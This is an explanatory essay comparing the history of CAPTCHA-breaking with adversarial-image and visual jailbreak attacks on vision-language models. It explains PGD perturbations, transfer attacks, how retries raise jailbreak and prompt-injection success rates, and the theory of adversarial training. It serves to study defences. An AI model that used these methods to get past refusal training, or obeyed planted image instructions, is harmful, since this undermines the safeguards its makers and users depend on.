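# What two decades of CAPTCHA arms races suggest about perturbation-based attacks on multimodal models

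## Background: CAPTCHAs, vision-language models and perturbed images

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades automatically, and that most people pass but current programs should fail. In the most familiar kind, a website visitor types a word shown in bent, crowded letters. Websites have used such tests since the late 1990s, and people have written programs to pass them for nearly as long. A newer contest involves AI models that accept pictures along with text. Attackers change a picture, sometimes too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the model misreads it or complies with a request that its makers trained it to refuse. The makers then try to build models that withstand the change. The CAPTCHA contest is more than twenty years old, so its history may offer hints about where the newer one is heading. The comparison needs care, because in a CAPTCHA the defender, rather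 than the attacker, alters the image.

### What a CAPTCHA is for

An operator, meaning the website or company that sets the CAPTCHA, uses it to protect something that is free to each person but worth taking in bulk by machine. *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, describes an online poll from November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted repeatedly, and each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. Free email services had a similar problem with programs that signed up for thousands of accounts a minute. A CAPTCHA makes voting twenty thousand times laborious, though it does little to stop a person from voting twice.

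Moni Naor proposed in a 1996 manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, that web services give anyone sending a request a small problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs often fail. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test in 1997, because people were using programs to submit web addresses in bulk to raise their sites' rankings. The patent for this test, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Abadi, Bharat and colleagues, 2001), describes a server that chooses random characters, distorts them, lays them over a noisy background such as a maze, and compares the visitor's answer with the original string. The inventors expected some abuse to continue by hand and hoped to cut it to "a manageable trickle". *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) cites AltaVista's chief scientist as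 saying that automated submissions fell by over 95%. In September 2000 Yahoo asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon for a test to keep programs out of its chat rooms. They produced Gimpy, which drew warped and sometimes overlapping English words, and coined the word CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". Yahoo adopted a simpler version with one distorted word.

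A solver is a program that tries to pass CAPTCHAs. To read distorted text, it must find where each character is (segmentation) and decide which character it is (recognition). Warping, clutter and overlapping letters make one or both steps harder. These distortions are all visible, and they come from a fixed generator with random settings that uses no information about any particular solver. The test depends on a perception gap, a difference between how people and a given model interpret the same image.

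### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Its core is a language model, which works on vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of letters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. Images also have to be turned into vectors that fit in the same sequence. Most current VLMs do this with a vision encoder, a projector and the language model itself, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient.

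According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's VLM Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square. The vision encoder computes a vector for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors that each cover an area 56 pixels square. The projector converts these "visual tokens" to the length that the language model uses. Other models compress less. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives a figure of 784 tokens for an image of the same size. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the previous model in that series, the image vectors go into the language model's context like those of any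 other token.

A vision-language model does not have to produce a written description of the picture that somebody could check before the language model acts on it. Every step from pixels to answer is also arithmetic, so anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would shift the output. An attacker cannot adjust text as finely, because a word can only be swapped for another word.

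Recognising what is in a picture and refusing to help with it are separate abilities. A VLM learns to recognise things from captions, documents and questions about images. It learns to refuse through further training on examples of how to respond. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) used 700 photographs and had a model write two requests for each, one harmless and one harmful only in combination with that photograph. A typical harmful combination is a picture of a fire and a question from someone very cold about the warmest spot to put their hands. The paper then trained VLMs on the resulting 1,400 examples, with a helpful answer to every harmless request and a refusal of every harmful one. This training changes how a model responds to a picture of a fire, but it relies on the model already being able to recognise the fire.

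A model may mention the danger in a request and still supply the harmful procedure, or it may look safe only because it failed to understand the request. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) describes both cases for requests that involve several images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, accordingly label each example by whether the model refused or complied, whatever the picture contained. An altered image can therefore affect either recognition, which is all that distorted-text CAPTCHAs tested, or the decision to refuse. It can make the model mistake one thing for another, or leave recognition intact and lead the model to comply when it would otherwise have refused.

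### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, that someone computes to make a model err. Unlike a CAPTCHA's distortion, it uses information about a model to target that model's weaknesses. Researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so at ε = 4/255 no value may change by more than four levels, about 1.6% of the range. But the attacker may change every value, and a colour image of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million of them.

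The standard way to find a good perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. Its gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image before every step. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, here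 those that change no pixel value by more than ε. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest point inside it. The method is called "descent" because using the gradient to increase the loss is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss.

With ε = 4/255 and α = 3/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 may range from 116 to 124. If its gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 123. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would raise it to 126, but the projection brings it back to 124. By the third step, changes elsewhere in the image may have turned the gradient negative, in which case the value drops to 121. Every other value in the image moves at the same time, and the attacker repeats these steps until the loss stops rising. An earlier technique, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε, which would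 move this value to 124.

In this form PGD pushes the model towards any wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes two other aims. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the output in advance and reduces the loss towards it. In a jailbreak, the attacker maximises the chance that the answer contains forbidden content. A visual-perturbation jailbreak is an adversarial perturbation that makes a VLM comply with requests its makers trained it to refuse. A typographic attack needs no gradients, because the attacker puts readable words in the picture and relies on the model to read them correctly.

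Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the target model's weights. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs. They can send many queries and learn from the answers, or compute the perturbation on a different model whose weights are available and try it on the target. If the perturbation also works on the target, it is said to transfer. Much of the practical danger depends on transfer, because many companies keep the weights of their best models private.

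Experimenters report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The choice of judge affects this rate. Li and colleagues label answers by first searching for 17 stock refusal phrases and then having OpenAI's GPT-4o reread the answers that contain none. If they used only the phrase list, a politely worded refusal could be counted as compliance. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed examples so that it withstands them. The demanding test of any defence is an adaptive attack, an attack designed with knowledge of that defence.

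### Who alters the image and who must read it

In both contests, one side alters the image, and the other owns the model that must interpret it correctly. Which side is the attacker varies across three cases.

| Case | Who alters the image | Who must read it | Must a person still read it? | Success for the altering side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text CAPTCHA | The operator, as defender | The solver, as attacker | Yes, every genuine visitor | People pass and solvers fail |
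| Jailbreak by the user | The user, as attacker | The provider's VLM | No | The VLM complies with a request its makers trained it to refuse |
| Image planted by a third party | An outsider, as attacker | A VLM working for someone else | It should look ordinary to anyone who sees it | The VLM errs or follows the outsider's instructions, and its user does not notice |

A CAPTCHA operator can distort a word only so much, because customers who cannot read it will leave. A user who jailbreaks a model in private has no such limit and could use an image of pure static, since nobody else has to look at it. A small ε in a jailbreak experiment is therefore mostly a research convention that helps compare attacks, and real attackers of this kind could ignore it. The limit matters somewhat more for a planted image, though it is easier to make an image look unremarkable than to make it legible to every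 visitor within seconds.

Better machine vision also has opposite effects in the two contests. It helped solvers defeat CAPTCHAs, which relied on programs being worse than people at reading bent letters. With perturbed images, the gap between human and machine perception helps the attacker, so narrowing it helps the defender. A model that saw exactly what people see would not mistake one object for another because of an invisible change. It might still comply with a request it ought to refuse, and it would still read the text in a typographic attack.

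In all three cases the attacker can study a defence that is already in place, but the defenders are not equally free to respond. Von Ahn and colleagues, who formally defined CAPTCHAs, assumed that attackers would know everything about the test except the random numbers used to generate each instance. They were reassured by the short life of each challenge. If a program solves one kind of problem, the operator can switch to another, and whatever the old test protected in the past stays protected. The owner of a VLM, by contrast, has to retrain the model or put filters around it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

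### Convergence, escalation and displacement

Convergence means that a successful attack becomes harder and stays hard despite repeated adaptive attacks. Attackers may need more computing time, more queries, more expertise or a more visible change. The Carnegie Mellon group wanted something similar for CAPTCHAs. According to Baird and Popat, its list of desired properties included resistance to automatic attack for many years, even if the test's algorithms were public. Evidence of convergence has to come from a series of attempts over time, because a defence that stops the attacks known when it was built may fall to the next one.

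In escalation, each side's next move undoes the other's gain, so neither side gains a lasting advantage. Replacing a beaten CAPTCHA with a new design is escalation if a solver for the new design soon follows. In the short term, escalation is easy to confuse with a lasting advantage for the defender, because the defender is ahead for a while after each new move.

Displacement means that the contest shifts from perception to something else, such as identity checks or limits on what a model may do. The AltaVista patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, already proposed early forms of this alongside its distorted characters. It suggested tying each answer to the visitor's network address and giving well-behaved users a password so that they would not have to solve more riddles. A comparable step for a VLM would be to require the user's approval before the model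 sends an email or spends money. A planted image might then mislead the model as easily as before but gain the attacker very little.

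## What the theory of CAPTCHAs and of adversarial robustness predicts

Cryptographers can seldom prove that a code is unbreakable. They usually prove that breaking it would also solve a problem that experts consider out of reach, such as factoring a very large number. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues tried to make the same kind of argument for CAPTCHAs. They could not prove that no program would ever pass, because people pass, and they counted the human brain as a program.

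### The formal definition of a CAPTCHA

Their definition begins with an "AI problem", which consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution for drawing them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program running for at most time τ answers a share δ of the instances correctly, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. An (α, β, η)-captcha is a test that meets two conditions:

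- At least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Anyone who has a program that passes it with probability greater than η can use that program to solve a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

A (0.95, 0.9, 0.1)-captcha is a test that at least 95% of people (α) would pass more than 90% of the time (β), and a program that passed it more than 10% of the time (η) would be a research advance. Only experiments on people can establish α and β, but η rests on expert opinion, and von Ahn and colleagues admitted that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. Only the test's random numbers may be secret. A test that drew on a secret book would therefore not qualify, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI.

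"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" proposes undoing image transformations as the hard problem behind a CAPTCHA. The generator picks an image from a known collection, applies a transformation from a known set, and shows the result. In one version, the program must recover the original image. In the other, it only has to give the image's label, such as the word in Yahoo's distorted-word test. A program can easily try every word in a dictionary, so the set of transformations has to be too large to try one by one.

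If the test simply asks for the label, the proof is immediate, because passing the test and solving the problem are the same thing. Another of their designs, MATCHA, needs a real argument. It shows two images and asks whether one is a transformed copy of the other. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that a program with success η on this test can be turned into one that recovers the original image with probability at least

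$$\frac{\eta}{1 + 2N(1-\eta)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the collection. With 1,000 equally likely images and η = 0.99, that is 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. At η = 0.5 the bound drops to 0.05%, which is worse than guessing. It has to be that weak, since a program that answers "same" every time already passes half the time.

### What a solver has to solve

Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs "win-win". Either a CAPTCHA stays unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. A program that undoes distortions could help copyright owners find slightly altered copies of their songs and pictures. A fast factoring method, by contrast, would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

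The second half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the hard problem is defined by one collection of images and one set of transformations. A program that beats Yahoo's test has by definition solved Yahoo's instance, even if it relies on some quirk of Yahoo's generator and can read nothing else. We can then conclude from the formal result only that the experts were wrong to think this instance hard. Von Ahn and colleagues came close to conceding this when they discussed a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. They noted that nobody had proved that such a program could read text under other distortions, although Malik and Mori considered it significant progress in text recognition generally.

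A solver can also pass the test without solving even the narrow instance. In *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security*, Caine and Hengartner examined the CAPTCHA on tickets.com, which showed visitors a seven-digit number. One server chose the number and a second drew it. The second kept no record of past requests, so a visitor could repeatedly request new pictures of the same number, each with a different font and background. Their bot compared the digits with stored templates and took a vote across the pictures. From one picture, it got an average of 5.4 digits right, which would yield the whole number only about one time in six if the errors were independent. With voting, it succeeded in all 40 simulated attacks, using an average of 7.2 pictures and just under ten seconds.

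The formal definition of a CAPTCHA assumes fresh randomness in every test, so its guarantee never covered a server that would redraw the same puzzle on request. Caine and Hengartner's remedy keeps the distortion but has the server that draws the picture also choose a new number each time, so the bot can no longer vote across several drawings of the same number. They concluded that a hard AI problem is necessary for a secure CAPTCHA but not sufficient. Their bot's success also did little to advance AI, since template matching was an old technique. A visual-perturbation jailbreak contributes even less, unless the model's owner sees the image and can train on it.

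### Repetition as a substitute for a security parameter

Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that AI problems have no equivalent of cryptography's security parameter, a setting that makes the attacker's job much harder while adding little work for the user. If an adversary learns to factor 1,024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can switch to 2,048-bit numbers. A CAPTCHA designer can warp words a little more, but no theory predicts how much harder that makes them for the best program to read. The researchers proposed that the operator instead set several challenges and accept only visitors who get enough of them right, which works as long as people do better than programs.

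The table compares a weak program with a strong one. It assumes that a person passes each challenge with probability 0.9 and that success on one challenge does not affect the chance of success on the next.

| Rule | Person (0.9) | Weak program (0.1) | Strong program (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 of 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Pass 2 of 2 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.640 |
| Pass at least 2 of 3 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.896 |
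| Pass at least 116 of 135 | 0.952 | practically 0 | 0.049 |

Requiring two passes out of two makes people as well as programs fail more often. Requiring two out of three works better against the weak program, because people fail less often than on a single challenge and the program almost always fails. But the same rule raises the strong program's pass rate. To get both errors below 5% against the strong program, the operator needs 135 challenges, which would take a visitor over 22 minutes at ten seconds each. In general, the number of challenges grows with $1/(\beta-\eta)^2$, so halving the gap between the pass rates of people and programs quadruples the number needed, and repetition doesn't help at all once programs match people.

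These figures apply to challenges set one after another. If the operator shows them all at once, a program could in principle exploit them jointly, so the arithmetic needs a separate proof. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2008) gave the first proof that a batch with a pass mark still widens the gap between people and programs, but its bound is loose. If people solve each challenge with probability 0.9, programs solve each with probability 0.8, and the pass mark is 85%, the bound requires about 34,000 challenges to limit a program's chance of passing to 5%. The number is this large because of the proof technique, and it does not imply a known attack on smaller batches.

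### Why retries favour a jailbreaker

Even after 135 challenges, the strong program gets through 4.9% of the time. If it starts 1,000 sessions, it will open about 49 accounts. For a jailbreaker, who may need only one answer, the ability to start again matters even more. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 299. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 tries, the model's owner would have to reduce $p$ to about 0.05%. A VLM has to refuse every try, because its owner can't require an attacker to succeed many times, as a CAPTCHA operator can.

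An experiment on text requests illustrates the effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight language model, without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, a judging model rated none of the answers as successes. When it answered each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the judge rated at least one answer as a success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes will count at least one in about 63% of batches of 100 harmless answers.

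The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from failures. Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than it predicts. But success rates averaged over many requests tend to rise more slowly than it predicts, because some requests are much harder than others. If half the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do, the average success rate is still 1% for one try, but only 43% after 100 tries.

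*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in data from text, image and audio jailbreaks. For any single request, the chance that all tries fail shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most models, the shortfall averaged over 159 requests shrinks only as a power of the number of tries, because a few very resistant requests hold down the average success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law and fits a different distribution of difficulty across requests.

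Success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Retrying helped less than the formula predicts, but it still raised the success rate from about one in twenty to more than half.

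Rate limits cap $K$, and bans make each failure risky. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, and the provider notices one failed try in ten and closes the account, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62%, so the protection depends on how much a new account costs. None of this applies to a model whose weights the attacker has downloaded. An attacker who computes perturbations on such a model and sends only the best one to a private target also hides most failures from the provider.

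### The objective of adversarial training

A model's owner can also try to lower $p$ itself. Adversarial training does this with an objective from Mądry and colleagues. Averaged over $n$ training images, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to image $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. This $\delta_i$ is unrelated to the δ in the definition of a CAPTCHA. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each image that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization is the defence, which chooses weights θ that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. In practice, the trainer computes perturbations against the current weights with PGD, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats.

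If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model on that image. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only those within $\mathcal{S}$, and a jailbreaker working in private need not stay within it. PGD may also miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients will not find much stronger perturbations, but they did not prove it. Certified defences do prove, image by image, that no allowed perturbation works. For jailbreaks, a request has many acceptable refusals and no single correct answer $y$, so the trainer must choose a loss that stands in for "refuses when it should".

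Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that among networks of a fixed structure there is a best one against an attacker who responds to it. They also proved that adversarial training with a suitable loss has that network as its target. But the best network might still perform badly, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find it.

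### Altering the image and moving last

The minimum is outside the maximum because the owner commits to the weights first and the attacker then chooses a perturbation knowing those weights. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that quantifies the advantage of moving last. Half of all data points are at 0 on a line and belong to class A. The rest belong to class B, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1, and the classifier can use either of two rules. One rule assigns only points near −1 to class B, and the other only points near +1. Without an attack, either rule misclassifies a quarter of the points.

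If the classifier commits to one rule, the attacker can make it wrong every time by moving class B to 0 and class A to wherever the rule predicts class B. If the attacker commits first, say to always moving class A to +1, the classifier can use the rule that doesn't label +1 as class B, and it errs half the time. In this example, the attacker's ability to move points raises the error from 1/4 to 1/2, and committing last raises it from 1/2 to 1. Randomising removes the advantage of committing last. When the classifier flips a coin between its rules and the attacker flips a coin between directions, the error is 3/4, and neither side can do better by knowing the other's odds. Meunier and colleagues proved that, in general, the order of commitment doesn't affect the best achievable error if both sides may randomise freely.

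A CAPTCHA's generator is fixed before the attacker starts building a solver. The definition of a CAPTCHA requires its code to be public, so the attacker can run the generator to produce unlimited labelled training pictures. The generator still draws a new picture for each visit after the solver is trained, but it doesn't tailor the picture to that solver. In a jailbreak, the deployed model is fixed and the attacker computes the perturbation against it. The attacker therefore adapts last in both contests, although the CAPTCHA solver reads images and the jailbreaker alters them. If altering images were the decisive advantage, the CAPTCHA operator would have it.

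A case from facial recognition helps to separate the two explanations. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb photographs before people post them online. The tools are meant to make a recognition model trained on the altered photographs fail to identify the same people in ordinary ones. People who use them move first and cannot move again, because a company may already have copied the pictures. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against a recognition model published the following March. LowKey failed against a recogniser built on OpenAI's CLIP, an image model released in the same month as LowKey. A company could therefore overcome the tools without knowing about them, by waiting for a better model. The paper adds that attacks on a model already in use favour the attacker, because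 the model's owner has to commit to a defence first.

The advantage therefore seems to depend more on who moves last than on who can alter the images. But it lasts only until the other side can respond. A CAPTCHA operator can replace the generator and a VLM's owner can retrain the model, but neither option helps someone whose photographs a company already has. When both sides can keep responding, the speed and cost of each response also matter.

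The first mover can also withhold information. An operator hides the random numbers used to generate each picture, and a provider can keep a model's weights private. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who must rely on transfer from a substitute model. It compares a game in which both sides choose at once with one in which the attacker first learns whether the owner has defended the target. Its analysis suggests that disclosing whether the target is defended can weaken its security, since the attacker may use that information to choose a better substitute.

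### What the theory leaves undecided

Whether a good defence exists for real images is still open. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, set out five possibilities for a classification task that ordinary training can handle:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but it takes too long to run.
3. A fast one exists, but learning it takes far more data.
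4. A fast one exists and the data suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
5. A fast one exists and a practical training method can find it, even if nobody has discovered that method yet.

Theorists have constructed artificial tasks that fall under each of the first four. For natural images, human vision is evidence against the first two, since people seem to recognise things quickly and robustly, if not perfectly. Von Ahn and colleagues used the same fact to explain why nobody could prove a CAPTCHA secure. This was a problem for CAPTCHA operators, but it is encouraging for anyone defending a VLM's perception because it suggests that robust recognition is possible.

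Degwekar and colleagues also make a win-win argument, about the fourth possibility. They proved that any task that fits it would yield one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and form the basis of much of cryptography. They would be very surprised to get cryptography out of ordinary picture classification, so they suggest that if a fast robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably a practical way to find it. Their proof uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", which weakens this conclusion, and they don't give a method for finding such a classifier or say when one might be found.

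*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect that robust models are a long way off. It estimates how many independent directions of variation exist among the images that a model confidently assigns to one class, and finds orders of magnitude more than among the natural images that people would put in that class. The region a model labels "cat" is therefore so large that almost any picture is close to some part of it, and patching individual perturbations removes very little of it. The paper argues that the number of directions probably has to fall to the human level before models can be robust.

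All of these results concern recognition, where human vision gives theorists some reason to think robustness is possible. They have no similar reason for optimism about refusal, because people can also be talked into helping with things they should refuse.

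## Laboratory attacks on distorted-text CAPTCHAs

Between 2003 and 2018, researchers broke one distorted-text CAPTCHA after another, and operators responded to many of the breaks with new designs. Most large websites have since dropped distorted text, but this is still the best-documented case of repeated attacks and redesigns in machine vision.

### Mori and Malik's attack on Gimpy

Gimpy showed ten words, some of them repeats, in overlapping pairs, and asked for any three. Yahoo's version, EZ-Gimpy, showed only one word. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described programs that beat both. The programs mark points along the edges in a picture and record, for each point, roughly where the other edge points lie around it. Bending a letter changes this record only slightly, so a program can match the record against those stored for undistorted letters or words.

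Mori and Malik tested two programs on EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that drew its words from a list of 561. The first program proposed letters at various places in the image, linked neighbouring proposals into strings, and kept only strings that matched a word on the list. The second looked for whole words. The generator's code was public, as the definition of a CAPTCHA requires, so Mori and Malik could make their own test images. On 191 of these, the letter-based program found the right word 158 times (83%) and the whole-word program 176 times (92%).

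In full Gimpy, the overlap made single letters almost impossible to read on their own, so only the whole-word program had a chance of passing. It used the first or last two letters, usually the clearest part of a word, to shortlist candidates from Gimpy's 411-word dictionary. After guessing one word of a pair, it deleted that word's edges and guessed the other word from what remained. It passed a third of 24 tests and got at least one word right in 92% of them. Mori and Malik noted that a program that reads each of three words correctly 70% of the time would be expected to pass about a third of tests, since 0.7³ is about 0.34.

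Both programs depended on a dictionary. In August 2004 Yahoo introduced a second design, which replaced words with random letters and digits and drew lines and arcs through them.

### How low a success rate counts as a break

Mori and Malik considered a program's 33% success rate enough to make Gimpy useless for keeping programs out, because a program can send thousands of requests. Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft wrote in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004) that a program should pass a human interaction proof, another name for a CAPTCHA, less than once in 10,000 tries, or 0.01%.

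They based this limit on the price of human labour. Suppose one automatic try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, so that each success costs $c/p$ on average. The attacker could instead pay a person $h$ to solve the test. The program is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If an automated attempt costs one ten-thousandth of what a person charges to solve a CAPTCHA, the limit on the automated success rate is 0.01%. Below that rate, hiring people is cheaper for the attacker, so even a CAPTCHA that meets this standard only raises the cost of abuse to the cost of human labour.

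Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that a CAPTCHA at sign-up for an email account would add at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message. Their lowest estimate of a message's value to a spammer was about 0.0025 cents, and many spammers earned five to ten times that. On these figures, even a CAPTCHA that no program could pass would have reduced a spammer's profit without eliminating it.

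A program that picked one of EZ-Gimpy's 561 words at random, without analyzing the image, would pass about 0.18% of the time, 18 times the 0.01% limit.

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell later used a looser standard in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), counting a scheme as broken at a 1% success rate. They thought 0.01% was too ambitious, partly because random guesses can succeed. At 1%, an attacker needs about 100 tries per success, which is easy unless the website limits attempts. Using 0.01% instead would not have changed their own results, because their program scored either zero or at least 2% on every scheme they tested. They also called for at least 1,000 test images that the program had not seen before, so that one easy image could not decide the result.

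### From picture to answer in five steps

Most early solvers worked in stages. Bursztein and colleagues divided the process into five:

1. **Cleaning.** The program converts the picture to black and white and removes background patterns and stray lines. It can, for example, shrink every dark shape by a pixel or two and then grow it back, which deletes thin lines but leaves thick letters.
2. **Segmentation.** It cuts the picture into pieces that should each hold one character.
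3. **Normalisation.** It scales the pieces to a common size and tidies them.
4. **Recognition.** A classifier, trained on labelled examples, assigns a character to each piece.
5. **Correction.** If the CAPTCHA uses real words, a spelling checker repairs near misses. On the news site Slashdot, relying more on the spelling checker and less on exact segmentation raised the success rate from 24% to 35%.

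Chellapilla and Simard had used a similar method on six schemes in 2004, without a dictionary or spelling checker. They labelled 2,500 images from each scheme by hand and used the same design of neural network to recognise the characters in all six. Only the segmentation routine was specific to each scheme. They then estimated the success rate on whole tests as

$$s \times r^{n}$$

where $s$ is the share of images that the program segments correctly, $r$ is the share of characters it recognises after correct segmentation, and $n$ is the average number of characters. The formula assumes that errors on different characters are independent.

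| Scheme | Segmentation ($s$) | Recognition per character ($r$) | Characters ($n$) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second design | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The program solved even the strongest scheme about once in 20 tries, roughly 490 times the maximum success rate that Chellapilla and Simard had set. Yahoo's redesign had removed the dictionary that Mori and Malik exploited, but this program had never used a dictionary. It did better on the new design than on the old one.

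Recognition rates varied little across the six schemes, while segmentation rates ranged from 10% to 95%. Poor segmentation was the main reason for the program's low pass rate on Google's test. The program would have passed 48% of the time with perfect segmentation and the same recogniser, but 10% of the time with perfect recognition and the same segmentation.

### Why designers moved the difficulty to segmentation

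Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues then measured how much distortion a recogniser could tolerate when it already knew where the character was. For each setting, they trained a neural network on 90,000 distorted characters and tested it on 10,000 new ones. Rotations of up to 45 degrees caused no errors, and the strongest warping of whole letters caused errors on 8% of characters. Only thick arcs drawn across the letters caused many more errors. At the highest density of arcs, the error rate was 34%, but the arcs had obliterated so much of each letter that it was unreadable.

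These error rates are far too low to protect a test. Even with perfect segmentation, an eight-character test meets the 0.01% limit only if $r^8$ is at most 0.0001. That requires $r$ to be about 0.32 or lower, so the solver would have to misread more than two-thirds of the characters. No distortion in the experiment caused an error rate close to this, even at settings that destroyed the letters.

Finding the characters is harder than recognising them. A program has to try its recogniser at many positions, most of which contain no character. No training set can cover everything that is not a character, so the recogniser tends to detect letters that are not there. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of candidates. If a program finds 20 candidates and only eight are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight.

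Microsoft built its next CAPTCHA on this principle. The design, which appeared on Hotmail in spring 2004, scattered arcs among the characters that a program could mistake for characters but people could easily ignore when reading. Chellapilla and Simard expected their earlier segmentation routines to fail on it, and a simple change of font, distortion or type of arc to force an attacker to do extensive new work.

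### One challenge through Yan and El Ahmad's attack

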